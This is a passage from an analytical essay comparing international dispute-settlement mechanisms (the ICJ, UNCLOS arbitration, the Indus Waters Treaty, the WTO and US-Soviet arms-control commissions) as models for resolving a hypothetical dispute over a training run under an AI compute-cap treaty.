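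The Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons shows how it can falter on a security question. The Court found that using such weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it left open whether a state could use them when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, which passed on the president's casting vote. They agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring those talks to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands later sued nuclear powers over that duty, but the Court dismissed the cases without ruling on the duty itself.

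The judges were bolder in their climate opinion of July 2025. They held that the climate treaties impose binding and "stringent" duties, and that breaches could have the full range of legal consequences, according to the United Nations' *President of International Court of Justice Cites Judicial Organ's Legal Duties*. They also called international law's role in solving the problem "important, but ultimately limited". Martin and Chajdukowska (2026) report in *UN urges States to adopt ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion* that on 20 May 2026 the General Assembly passed a resolution urging states to act on the opinion. Kouchakji, in *Climate crisis*, expects it to serve as a reference point for future climate lawsuits.

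In a third opinion, closer to B's problem, the International Labour Organization asked the Court whether its Convention No. 87, which never mentions strikes, protects a right to strike. The Court answered in 2026, more than two years after the request. The UN could likewise ask whether "training" includes data generation, without accusing anyone. A might object that the request was really a lawsuit to which it had not consented. In 1923 the Court's predecessor refused to give an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Russia because Russia had not consented, but the present Court has never refused a request for that reason.

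### The synthetic data case in The Hague

The Court would be well placed to decide whether the extra 6 x 10^23 FLOP counts towards the cap. The judges would consider the ordinary meaning of "training", the rest of the treaty, its purpose and the parties' later practice. B could point to EU guidelines, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports include synthetic data generation in the computing that providers must report. A could reply that the EU had to state this explicitly and that the treaty's negotiators did not do so. After either ruling, every developer would know whether such computing counts.

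The judges are much less suited to establishing how much computing A used. B would bear the burden of proof, as Argentina did, and would have to show A any intelligence it wanted the Court to rely on. A could probably withhold some of its own records, since the Court drew no conclusion against the British in the Corfu Channel case when they refused to hand over naval orders on grounds of secrecy. Court-appointed experts would still need A's permission to enter the data centre.

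The judges could, however, test A's excuse as they tested Japan's. As a rule of thumb, training a model on a text takes about three times as much computing as generating that text with a model of the same size. If A's old and new models were the same size, 6 x 10^23 FLOP would have generated about 2.25 times as much text as an 8 x 10^23 FLOP training run could use in a single pass. A would have to explain the surplus, perhaps by saying that it discarded most of the output or used a larger model to write it. Experts could question A's engineers about either answer, and A should have records to support it.

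The treaty could also divide the work of settling disputes. Under the aviation treaty, states take some disputes first to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization and can then appeal to the Court. Iran filed such an appeal in April 2025 against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain (International Court of Justice, 2025). In an AI treaty, inspectors could measure the training run, a council could rule on it, and the Court could hear appeals about what the treaty's words mean.

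## The case for arbitration and trade-style panels

Arbitration would give A and B a say in who judges them, so the tribunal could include engineers who understand data centres. Its award would bind both states, as a judgment of the International Court of Justice would. A government that refuses to put a secret training run before the Court's 15 judges might accept five people it has helped to vet, sitting in private. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, also uses small panels, and its rules were meant to stop the loser from blocking the result. Both systems have decided many cases, but in the past decade China and India have rejected arbitral awards against them, and the United States has disabled the WTO's appeal stage.

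### Filling the seats

Vermeer and Akande explain that when two states agree to arbitrate after a dispute has begun, they can define its scope themselves and authorise the arbitrators to decide by what is fair instead of by legal rules.

Arbitration is harder when a state that agreed to it in a treaty now refuses to take part. The best-known solution is in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets each party choose in advance between the ICJ, a standing tribunal in Hamburg and two kinds of arbitration. If the two sides have made no choice, or different ones, the case goes to arbitration under the convention's Annex VII.

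Each party to the convention may nominate four people to a list that the UN Secretary-General keeps. The claimant names one of the five arbitrators in its notice, and the respondent has 30 days to name another. The two sides have 60 days to agree on the remaining three, who normally come from other countries. If the respondent does nothing, the claimant can ask the president of the Hamburg tribunal to fill the empty seats, and the president has 30 days to do so. The case then continues without the respondent, subject to the same checks as at the ICJ. The arbitrators' award is final unless the two states agreed beforehand to allow an appeal.

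Appointing arbitrators takes time, so the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg can issue interim orders until they are in place. In October 2013 the Netherlands asked it to order Russia to release the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* and the 30 people Russia had detained, and it did so a month later. Russia stayed away from the hearing and never admitted that it was obeying the order, but it let the crew go home within weeks under an amnesty, released the ship in 2014 and paid 2.7 million euros in a settlement in 2019.

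Annex VIII of the convention offers specialist panels for fisheries, the marine environment, marine research and shipping. The relevant UN body keeps the list of experts for each field, and every state can nominate two people to each list. Each side picks two of the five panel members, and the Secretary-General appoints the president if the two sides cannot agree on one. Two states can also ask a panel to establish only the facts, and its findings are then conclusive between them unless they agree otherwise. Fact-finding like this would suit A and B's dispute over how many operations the run took. But a state can bring a case under Annex VIII only if both sides have chosen it, and no states are known to have used it.

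States that go to arbitration can also decide who attends the hearings, what the tribunal publishes and who sees the evidence. In a boundary case between Guyana and Suriname, the arbitrators appointed a law professor as an independent expert to handle a dispute over access to archive files. A similar expert could read A's computing logs or B's intelligence and pass on only what the tribunal needed.

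Many of these tribunals use the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which despite its name is an office that provides staff and hearing rooms. In June 2026 it was handling seven arbitrations between states (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage*, 2026).

### The South China Sea award

In January 2013 the Philippines brought an Annex VII case challenging China's claim to the waters inside the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea. China sent the notice back and refused to take part. The president of the Hamburg tribunal therefore appointed four of the five arbitrators, including the one China could have named, and the Philippines paid both states' shares of the costs.

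China published a paper in December 2014 arguing that the arbitrators in the South China Sea case had no jurisdiction. The arbitrators treated the paper as a formal objection and ruled on it before turning to the merits. They also appointed their own specialists in coral reefs, navigation and seabed surveys, which the ICJ has seldom done.

On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources inside the line. They found that none of the Spratly Islands was entitled to a 200-mile economic zone and that China had severely damaged the reefs. China declared the award null and void and has not changed its position.

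While the case was running, China turned seven reefs into artificial islands. The arbitrators could only find afterwards that China had made the dispute worse. If an AI case took three and a half years, A could finish its model, copy it and build the next one from it before the ruling.

Supporters of arbitration argue that the 2016 South China Sea award still matters because other governments now use it when they object to Chinese claims. The United States aligned its position with most of the award in 2020, although it has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China has probably lost some diplomatic support as a result, but its ships still confront Philippine boats in the waters the case covered.

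### Questions, differences and disputes

Under the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan, the type of disagreement determines who hears it. The treaty gives Pakistan the use of the Indus basin's three western rivers and India the three eastern ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers within strict design limits, including one on "pondage", the water a plant may store for short periods. An AI treaty would have similar limits on otherwise legal activities.

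Any problem starts as a "question", which goes to the Permanent Indus Commission. The Commission has one commissioner from each country, ordinarily a senior engineer. The commissioners meet at least once a year, and either can require a prompt inspection of a site on the rivers.

If the commissioners cannot agree, the question becomes a "difference". Either commissioner can ask for a neutral expert if they believe the difference falls under one of the 23 technical topics listed in an annex to the treaty. The expert is an engineer, and the expert's decision is binding.

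A difference becomes a "dispute" if it falls outside the list or if the expert considers it unsuitable for an engineer. The two governments then negotiate, with mediators if they wish. Either government can demand a court of arbitration if it thinks the talks are unlikely to succeed, or if the other side is still stalling a month after being invited to negotiate. The court has seven seats. Each government fills two, and if the governments do not agree on the other three, outsiders named in the treaty can choose them. For the engineer's seat, these outsiders include the heads of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Imperial College London.

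Both of the Indus Waters Treaty's procedures, a neutral expert and a court of arbitration, used to work. At the Baglihar dam, India planned 37.5 million cubic metres of operating storage, and Pakistan calculated that the treaty allowed only 6.22 million. In 2007 the neutral expert allowed 32.56 million, and India kept to it. Pakistan took the Kishenganga project to arbitration in 2010. The court told India to pause some permanent works on the riverbed during the case, and India complied. The final award let India divert water but required it to leave a minimum flow for Pakistan. The expert took about a year and a half and the court about three years, according to a fact sheet from the World Bank (2018, since updated), which helped negotiate the treaty.

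### Two forums for one dam

In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration to examine the designs of Kishenganga and a larger plant at Ratle, and India asked for a neutral expert to examine them. Under the treaty, the World Bank appoints people to both procedures but cannot decide which should come first. In December the Bank paused both and tried to broker a compromise. It gave up in March 2022 and that October appointed both an expert, Michel Lino, and a chairman for the court, Sean Murphy. It warned that running the two together posed "practical and legal challenges", according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026).

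India argues that Pakistan had no right to start the arbitration alone. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026) also argues that one commissioner can send a difference to a neutral expert, but only both commissioners together, or the expert, can turn it into a dispute. The treaty offers some support for this. It bars the steps that lead to arbitration while an expert is dealing with the difference, and it lists design questions of this kind among those for an expert. India also points out that Pakistan asked for an expert in 2015 and then withdrew the request.

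But a difference that falls outside the list becomes a dispute without anyone's agreement, and either government can then demand a court. In July 2023 the arbitrators unanimously rejected India's objections, essentially because no request for an expert was pending when Pakistan started the arbitration. In January 2025 Lino ruled that he too was competent to decide all the points India had put to him. India therefore had the forum it wanted, but Pakistan's arbitration also went ahead, and India refused to attend it.

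The court has only five members because India left its two seats empty. The members include a hydrologist, a former manager of an Australian river basin, and Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, one of the two dissenting judges in the *Pulp Mills* case.

### India's abeyance and the awards since

Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day, India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism. The treaty has no procedure for abeyance. Under Article XII, it stays in force until the two governments ratify another treaty to end it.

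The arbitrators carried on without India. In June 2025 they ruled that India's announcement did not remove their competence, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* reported. In August they held that India must let the western rivers flow to Pakistan and that judges should read the exceptions strictly. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, they also ruled that a court's awards control what later neutral experts and courts may decide, which meant that one of the two forums was ruling on the dispute between them.

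An award of 15 May 2026 dealt with how to calculate pondage, a technical problem similar to counting FLOP. A higher assumed output justifies a larger reservoir, so a government has a reason to exaggerate its forecast. The arbitrators required India to use a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" forecast that matches how it will actually run the plant. They presume that a forecast complies if the plant supplies power at peak demand and spreads its output over the week to meet the grid's needs. Otherwise India must produce data to justify it. Arbitrators in an AI case could treat A's data generation the same way, presuming it genuine if the volume fits the declared run and asking A for records if it doesn't.

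India did not answer an invitation to the April hearing on the status of the Indus Waters Treaty, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). On 31 August the court held unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force. It found that none of the reasons India had given in public, including terrorism, an alleged material breach by Pakistan, climate change and armed conflict, justified suspending or ending the treaty, The Indian Express reported in *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules*.

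It also forbade India to pour concrete for the Ratle dam wall and power intake above certain levels. Latif (2026) reported in *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* that this limit lasts until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, which the court expects in July 2027. The Indian Express wrote that the expert's work had stopped after the abeyance, but the court's date implies that he is continuing. If he finishes then, the two governments will have waited 11 years for a decision on the dam's design.

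India replied that the court had "no jurisdiction whatsoever" and that its rulings would not affect Indian projects, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). Pakistan has written to the UN Security Council twice this year. On 20 November, when Pakistan's climate minister was in Delhi for a regional forum, India's foreign ministry said there was "absolutely no change" in its position on the treaty, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘No change on Indus Waters Treaty stance’*.

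India obeyed an interim order in 2011 but rejected a similar one under the same treaty in 2026, because by then it saw the treaty as part of a wider conflict with Pakistan and no longer wanted the benefits of keeping it. An AI treaty between rivals would run the same risk, because a crisis over Taiwan or a cyberattack could lead either side to suspend the cap for reasons unrelated to AI.

### A WTO case, step by step

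Under the WTO's rules, a government that thinks another has broken a trade agreement can start a case without the other's consent to it, and each later stage has a deadline. All the members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt the rulings.

| Stage | What happens | Time limit | Can the accused state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The complainant asks for talks | 10 days to reply, 30 to begin talks, 60 to settle | No; if it refuses to talk, the complainant can ask for a panel |
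| Choosing a panel | The members set up a panel, usually of three people; the Director-General can name them if the parties cannot agree within 20 days | 10 days for the Director-General to appoint | It can delay the panel by one meeting |
| Panel report | The panel hears both sides and reports | Normally 6 months, at most 9 | No |
| Appeal | Three of the Appellate Body's seven members review points of law | 60 days, at most 90 | Either side may appeal |
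| Adoption | The report takes effect unless every member objects | 60 days after a panel report, or 30 after an appeal report | Only if the winner also objects |
| Compliance | The loser changes its law or policy | A "reasonable period", as a guide up to 15 months | It can dispute whether it has complied |
| Retaliation | The winner may withdraw trade concessions worth what it has lost | 30 days after the compliance period, or 60 if arbitrators check the amount | Only if every member rejects the request |

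Reverse consensus, the rule for adopting reports, was a major innovation of 1995. Previously, a report needed everyone's agreement, so the loser could veto it. Under the new rule, a report is adopted unless everyone, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Large powers accepted this for more than two decades and frequently brought cases against each other. The United States has filed 124 complaints and the European Union 114, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

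In practice, disputes can run well past the deadlines. The United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus in 2004, but only in 2019 did it receive permission to retaliate against up to 7.5 billion dollars of trade a year.

### Appeals into the void

Reverse consensus applies to adopting rulings but not to appointing the people who make them. Appointing a member of the Appellate Body still requires every government to agree, and the United States began withholding its agreement. It argued that the body had overstepped its mandate, missed its deadlines and treated its past rulings as binding. In December 2019 two of the last three members finished their terms, leaving one member when the rules require three to hear an appeal. The United States blocked the selection of new members for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For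 100th Time*).

WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore appeal to the vacant Appellate Body and so block both the report's adoption and the winner's right to retaliate. Indonesia did this in 2022 after the EU won a case against its ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did it after losing cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs. According to the Mail & Guardian, the head of the WTO's legal division counted 25 such "appeals into the void" by September 2026, four of them in the past year.

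Governments had brought 55 new cases to the WTO between the breakdown and October, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). In the two years to March, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled another eight disputes themselves. The panels evidently remain somewhat useful, but a ruling now takes effect only if the losing government allows it.

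Some WTO members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Since 2020 it has let them appeal to three arbitrators from a pool of ten, who aim to rule within 90 days. Its members promise not to appeal into the void against each other. WTO rules let states arbitrate by agreement, so the arrangement needed no American approval. It had 61 members in March 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

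China belongs to the interim arrangement that some WTO members use to arbitrate trade appeals. In 2025 it lost much of an appeal in a case the EU had brought over Chinese court orders in patent disputes, and it said it would comply. China called the South China Sea award void, but it has accepted binding arbitration on trade, where it often gains from suing others. The United States has not joined the arrangement.

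The arrangement is meant to be temporary, but a permanent fix is not close. The WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told reporters in late October that reform talks were moving "much more slowly than we'd like", according to The Jakarta Post. The Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) was no more hopeful.

### What an AI treaty could copy

Scher and colleagues' draft gives the United States and China a veto each on the Executive Council, so either could block a finding against itself. Reverse consensus would solve this problem. If a panel found that one of them had exceeded the cap, the finding would stand unless both rejected it. The accused country could not block the finding, because the other would not reject a finding in its favour. The other country would not be deciding the case alone, because the finding would come from the panel.

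Negotiators would need to protect the panel's appointments in the same way. They could copy Annex VII, which provides for a list of candidates nominated in advance, a short deadline and an outsider who fills any empty seats. The outsider also needs a deadline and a substitute, since the World Bank left both Indus procedures without a chairman or an expert for six years. Candidates would be scarcer than in maritime law. Many people who understand large training runs are American or Chinese, or have worked for the developers under suspicion, so excluding the parties' nationals would rule out many qualified candidates.

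The WTO's remedy does not transfer well to an AI treaty. Withdrawing concessions works in trade because the response matches the harm. The winner has lost sales, and it recovers the value by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Under an AI treaty, the literal equivalent would let B exceed the cap by 4 x 10^23 FLOP, the same amount by which it says A did. There would then be two dangerous models, and every other party would be worse off. The loser of a WTO case must also change its policy but normally owes nothing for the damage already done. That suits trade better than AI, because a government can repeal a tariff more easily than it can recover a model that has been copied.

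A better precedent is the trade rule that lets the winner ask to withdraw benefits in a different sector if retaliation in the same one would be ineffective. An AI treaty could likewise allow B to cut off chip exports, cloud services or access to shared research. Losing these would hurt A without adding to the danger, although it would not undo the training.

### The Indus ladder and the disputed run

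B would first raise its estimate of 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP as a question in a joint commission of AI engineers. Under the Indus rules, B's commissioner could require a prompt visit to the data centre. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, A could veto the inspection if A sat on the Council. If A's ministry had not known about the data generation, a corrected declaration might settle the matter in the commission.

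If the commissioners disagreed, B could ask a neutral expert to measure how much computing A had used and for what. The findings might settle the case without lawyers. If the total was 10^24 FLOP or less, A kept to the cap on either reading of "training". A's declared run left room for another 2 x 10^23 FLOP, so if A used more than that amount of the extra computing to adjust the new model, it broke the cap on either reading. Arbitrators would need to decide what "training" means only if the total exceeded 10^24 FLOP but no more than 2 x 10^23 of the extra went into adjusting the model, with the rest used to generate data.

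It makes sense, then, for the expert to go first, but A and B might well fight over the forum as India and Pakistan did. A could say that the meaning of "training" is a technical matter and ask for an expert, and under the Indus rules the arbitrators would then have to wait. The treaty should name one person to assign each issue to the expert or the arbitrators within a few days, let both work at the same time, and give the arbitrators the final say on what the text means. The expert's numbers would stand unless they contained an obvious error.

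The Ratle order is a possible model for what should happen in the meantime. The court let India keep building the dam, but only up to a set height until the expert had ruled. Arbitrators could likewise let A continue a training run up to a set number of operations. If the run was over, they could forbid A to deploy the model or train a successor from it until 90 days after the expert's report. India has said it will ignore its limit, but Pakistan can at least check satellite pictures for a rising dam wall. B would find it much harder to tell whether A was still training.

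## The case for private commissions between rival powers

Under the Indus Waters Treaty, a neutral expert or a court takes over when the joint commission cannot agree. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow provided only a commission, where American and Soviet (later Russian) officials met in private. If they could not agree, the treaties did not provide for a third party to settle the dispute. Supporters like this model because rival great powers have used it for their most sensitive weapons. It worked well on a series of questions in the 1970s but badly on the most serious accusations since.

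### Three commissions

The Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) came out of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. It also served the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, which came from the same negotiations, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union were to use the SCC for compliance questions and situations "which may be considered ambiguous", so either could raise a concern without alleging a breach. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty has nearly the same phrase.

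The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972) between the United States and the Soviet Union gave each side a commissioner, a deputy and as many staff as its government wanted. The commissioners met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session. Under regulations that their Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) adopted in 1973, they took turns chairing meetings, brought their own experts and could write to each other between sessions. The meetings were private, and the SCC could publish nothing about them unless both commissioners agreed.

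The SCC did not vote. Either side could block any outcome, as the United States and China could on Scher and colleagues' Executive Council, but the SCC had no power to find a violation. When the commissioners agreed, they could record the result in matching English and Russian texts, which could explain what a treaty term meant or set out how to dismantle a missile silo. Changing the treaty itself required an amendment.

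The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing published about six weeks later, describes how the American side prepared. Intelligence agencies studied the evidence, a group of officials from several departments made a recommendation, and the president decided whether to raise the matter. A senior intelligence officer joined the delegation to advise the commissioner on how to describe a suspicion without revealing how the United States had formed it.

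Later treaties kept the basic design. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its Special Verification Commission met whenever either side asked, to resolve compliance questions and agree on improvements to how the treaty worked. In 1989 it produced a detailed agreement on inspection procedures. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission that was supposed to meet at least twice a year. It could change the treaty's technical protocol without a formal amendment, as long as the change did not affect either side's substantive rights. A treaty on AI training would need a similar power, because its technical terms would go out of date quickly.

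### What the commissioners settled in the 1970s

By July 1979 the Americans had raised eight compliance questions and the Soviets six, according to a State Department report that the Senate committee printed with its hearing. Many of these questions first came up around a special session in early 1975, which the United States had requested.

One case concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that the radar was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty forbade testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode", but the negotiators had never agreed on what that meant. The United States and Soviet Union's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) contains only an American interpretation, which did not bind Moscow. The Soviets might have been turning the SA-5 into a forbidden missile defence,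 or using its radar to measure their own missile tests, a use they considered legal. In the SCC they denied any forbidden testing, and the activity stopped shortly afterwards.

The commissioners then wrote the missing definition. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement*, which FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* dates to 1 November 1978, specifies what a missile, launcher or radar must do to count as "tested in an ABM mode". It exempts radars that track satellites, warn of an attack or serve only as test instruments. It also closes the gap that the SA-5 had exposed. The two governments promised not to use air defence radars at test ranges to measure strategic missiles, even as instruments, and not to test air defence and ABM equipment at the same range at the same time. Washington got a rule against the conduct that had worried it without Moscow having to admit anything.

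In another case the Soviets admitted a breach before the Americans raised it. They were due to dismantle 51 old missile launchers by early 1976 to make room for new ones on submarines, but had not finished with 41 of them. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed that no more submarines with replacement launchers would begin sea trials until then, and they kept both promises.

| Question | Raised by | Explanation | How it ended |
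|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar silos at Soviet missile bases, found in 1973 | United States | They were launch control posts | Further intelligence supported the explanation, and the Americans closed the matter in 1977 |
| The SS-19, a new missile much larger than other "light" missiles | United States | The two sides had no agreed definition of "heavy" | The commissioners left it to the SALT II negotiators, who agreed on one |
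| A new ABM radar on the Kamchatka peninsula, 1975 | United States | Kamchatka was already a test range in 1972 | An agreed list of test ranges, and notice within 30 days of starting to build at a new one |
| A net over a test silo, 1977 | United States | The Interim Agreement did not apply | The Soviets removed the net |
| Large shelters over American missile silos | Soviet Union | They kept out the weather | The Americans nearly halved their size in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |
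| 177 disused American missile launchers | Soviet Union | They were obsolete before the agreement | The Americans described their condition, and discussion ended in 1975 |
| An abandoned ABM site in Montana | Soviet Union | The Americans had dismantled it as agreed | The Americans showed before-and-after photographs |

The State Department had a reason to present a clean record, since President Carter wanted the Senate to approve the SALT II treaty. By the department's own account, some of the questions had no strategic importance. The dispute over the SS-19 missile did matter, and the SCC could not resolve it. Negotiators put their definition of a heavy missile into SALT II, which the Senate never approved.

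The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* was harsher, arguing that the Soviets had deliberately left terms undefined to protect weapons they were developing or about to test. If so, the SCC was closing loopholes only after the Soviets had finished using them. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, an earlier compliance report, in 1978, had already failed to persuade Senate sceptics.

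### Why rivals accept this procedure

Supporters point first to secrecy, since no foreign judge or international inspector sees either side's military secrets in a private commission. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, told the senators that he knew of no case in which protecting intelligence sources had stopped the United States from raising or defending a question. At the International Court of Justice, by contrast, B would have to share its intelligence with the judges as well as with A.

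Graybeal also saw a danger that the Soviets could use the meetings to learn what American intelligence could and could not detect. He thought their uncertainty about this was one of the best deterrents to cheating. A commissioner therefore has to reveal enough to get a serious answer, but not so much that the other side learns to hide future violations better.

Privacy also makes it easier to back down. Graybeal said the two sides could discuss an odd activity without outsiders immediately concluding that there was a violation and that the agreements were "coming unglued". The Soviets removed the net in 1977 while still insisting they were entitled to it, which would have been harder after a public judgment against them.

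Finally, the people who write the clarification know the equipment and have to work under the wording they choose. But Graybeal warned against too much precision. An exact numerical limit on a loosely defined activity can show the other side how to design around it, while general wording leaves more room to object.

Secrecy causes problems at home. The American commissioners briefed congressional committees, but newspapers printed leaked accusations before the 1975 session, and the Soviets complained. They complained again when the US government published its compliance report in 1978. Graybeal held that neither commissioner could veto his own government's decision to publish.

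Secrecy does more harm when a treaty has other parties. If A and B settled the meaning of "training" in private, every other government would still be keeping to the cap without knowing whether A had done so. After the Soviet Union broke up, the regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission (1997) gave Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the right to representation alongside the United States and Russia. Officials from all five signed two agreed statements on defences against shorter-range missiles, according to the Acronym Institute. President Clinton never submitted the package to the Senate, where many Republicans regarded it as a new treaty in disguise, and it never took effect. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

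### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American satellites spotted a very large radar under construction north of Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. This one was about 800 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Siberia. Such a radar could also help direct a missile defence.

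The United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the SCC that autumn. The Soviets replied that it would track objects in space, a purpose for which the treaty allowed radars anywhere. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later he called it a violation without that qualification. Moscow answered with accusations about American radars in Greenland and Britain. The SCC still did technical work during these years. FAS lists a June 1985 common understanding on air defence radars at test ranges, but nothing on Krasnoyarsk.

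In 1987 the Soviets let a group of American congressmen inspect the site, and soon afterwards stopped building. The first two five-year reviews of the treaty had ended in joint communiqués, but after the third, in 1988, each government issued its own statement. In its statement, the United States threatened to declare a material breach, which under the *Vienna Convention* could have justified suspending the treaty.

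In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The following month he told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. Soviet officials later explained that the planners had known this and had chosen the inland site because building in the far north would have cost much more. The SCC had spent six years discussing an explanation that the Soviet government knew was false.

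### The 9M729 missile

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty also lasted about six years. The United States first raised its suspicions about a banned cruise missile with Russia in May 2013, and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia replied that it did not know which missile the United States meant. Washington avoided naming the missile in public for years, although it said it had given Moscow enough information to identify it.

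The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016, for the first time since 2003, and again in December 2017. Just before the second meeting, the Americans published the missile's Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged the missile existed but said its range was 480 kilometres, 20 below the limit.

According to the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, Russia had tested the missile in two ways that each looked legal on its own. It first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed in tests of missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. NATO governments supported this conclusion.

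The INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had no right to inspect. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launch canister in Moscow, but nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at its container. Similarly, if A showed inspectors its finished model, they couldn't tell from the file how much computing went into it. Russia also accused the United States of deploying launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles, which Washington denied. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August.

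### New START

The Bilateral Consultative Commission met regularly for a decade. It dealt with routine matters, such as which missile test data the two sides would exchange each year. It also discussed, but never settled, a Russian complaint that the Americans had converted some submarine launchers and bombers in a way that Russia could not verify.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, citing sanctions that made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. The commission, which had last met in October 2021, was due to discuss this in Cairo at the end of November. Russia called off the meeting the day before, and its officials blamed American support for Ukraine. In January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing both the inspections and the meeting.

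President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, although the treaty provided only for withdrawal. The United States responded by withholding its own data. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an extension, and President Trump called that day for a new and better one. The two countries also agreed to resume high-level military talks. Russia's foreign minister said the following week that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. With the inspections, data exchanges and commission gone, each side had to rely on its own intelligence to check whether the other was staying within the limits.

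### Why some questions ended well

In most of the 1970s cases, the two sides agreed on what had happened but disagreed about its purpose or whether a rule covered it. The accused government could stop without giving up much, since a net or a shelter is cheap. The Krasnoyarsk dispute also began with agreed facts, because the radar was visible to satellites, but the Soviet explanation was a lie, and correcting the breach meant demolishing a major military project. Russia later built and deployed a missile that it would have had to destroy to comply.

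The commission let the Americans ask the Soviets about the launch control silos, but they still had to check the answer themselves, because a false explanation can sound the same as an honest one in a meeting. The Americans accepted the Soviet explanation because further intelligence supported it.

Relations between the two countries mattered at least as much. In the 1970s both wanted a second SALT treaty, and either could have lost it by refusing to compromise over a radar. The Krasnoyarsk radar had not changed between 1983 and 1989, but by 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted a treaty reducing strategic weapons, and the Americans had made it clear that the radar was an obstacle. New START is the clearest case. The war in Ukraine broke up its commission even though neither side was accusing the other of exceeding the warhead limit when Russia stopped attending.

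These cases are too few to separate the effects of a bad relationship from those of a deliberate breach, because the two often occur together. The 1985 understanding suggests that rivals on poor terms can at least agree on minor technical rules. A commission under an AI treaty between the United States and China would have to do more than that, since a dispute over a frontier model would be major.

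### What Washington and Beijing have already tried

China and the United States have never had a commission of this kind for strategic weapons, but in trade they have tried consultation without outside judges. The Phase One agreement of January 2020 set up an office in each government to receive complaints. An unresolved complaint moved up to deputy ministers and then to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier, within about three months.

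If they still disagreed, the complaining government could suspend one of its own obligations or take another proportionate measure. The other side could not retaliate if it thought the measure was taken in good faith. If it thought otherwise, its remedy was to leave the agreement. Unlike the nuclear commissions, this arrangement gave the complainant a deadline after which it could act without ending the agreement.

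In practice, nobody used the remedy. China had promised to buy 200 billion dollars of American goods and services above 2017 levels over two years, and the economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought none of the extra. The United States complained but left the agreement in place. It may have judged that a fight would cost more than the missing purchases were worth, and the pandemic had made it harder to assign blame. In October 2025, the United States used its own trade law, rather than the agreement's remedy, to open an investigation into China's compliance.

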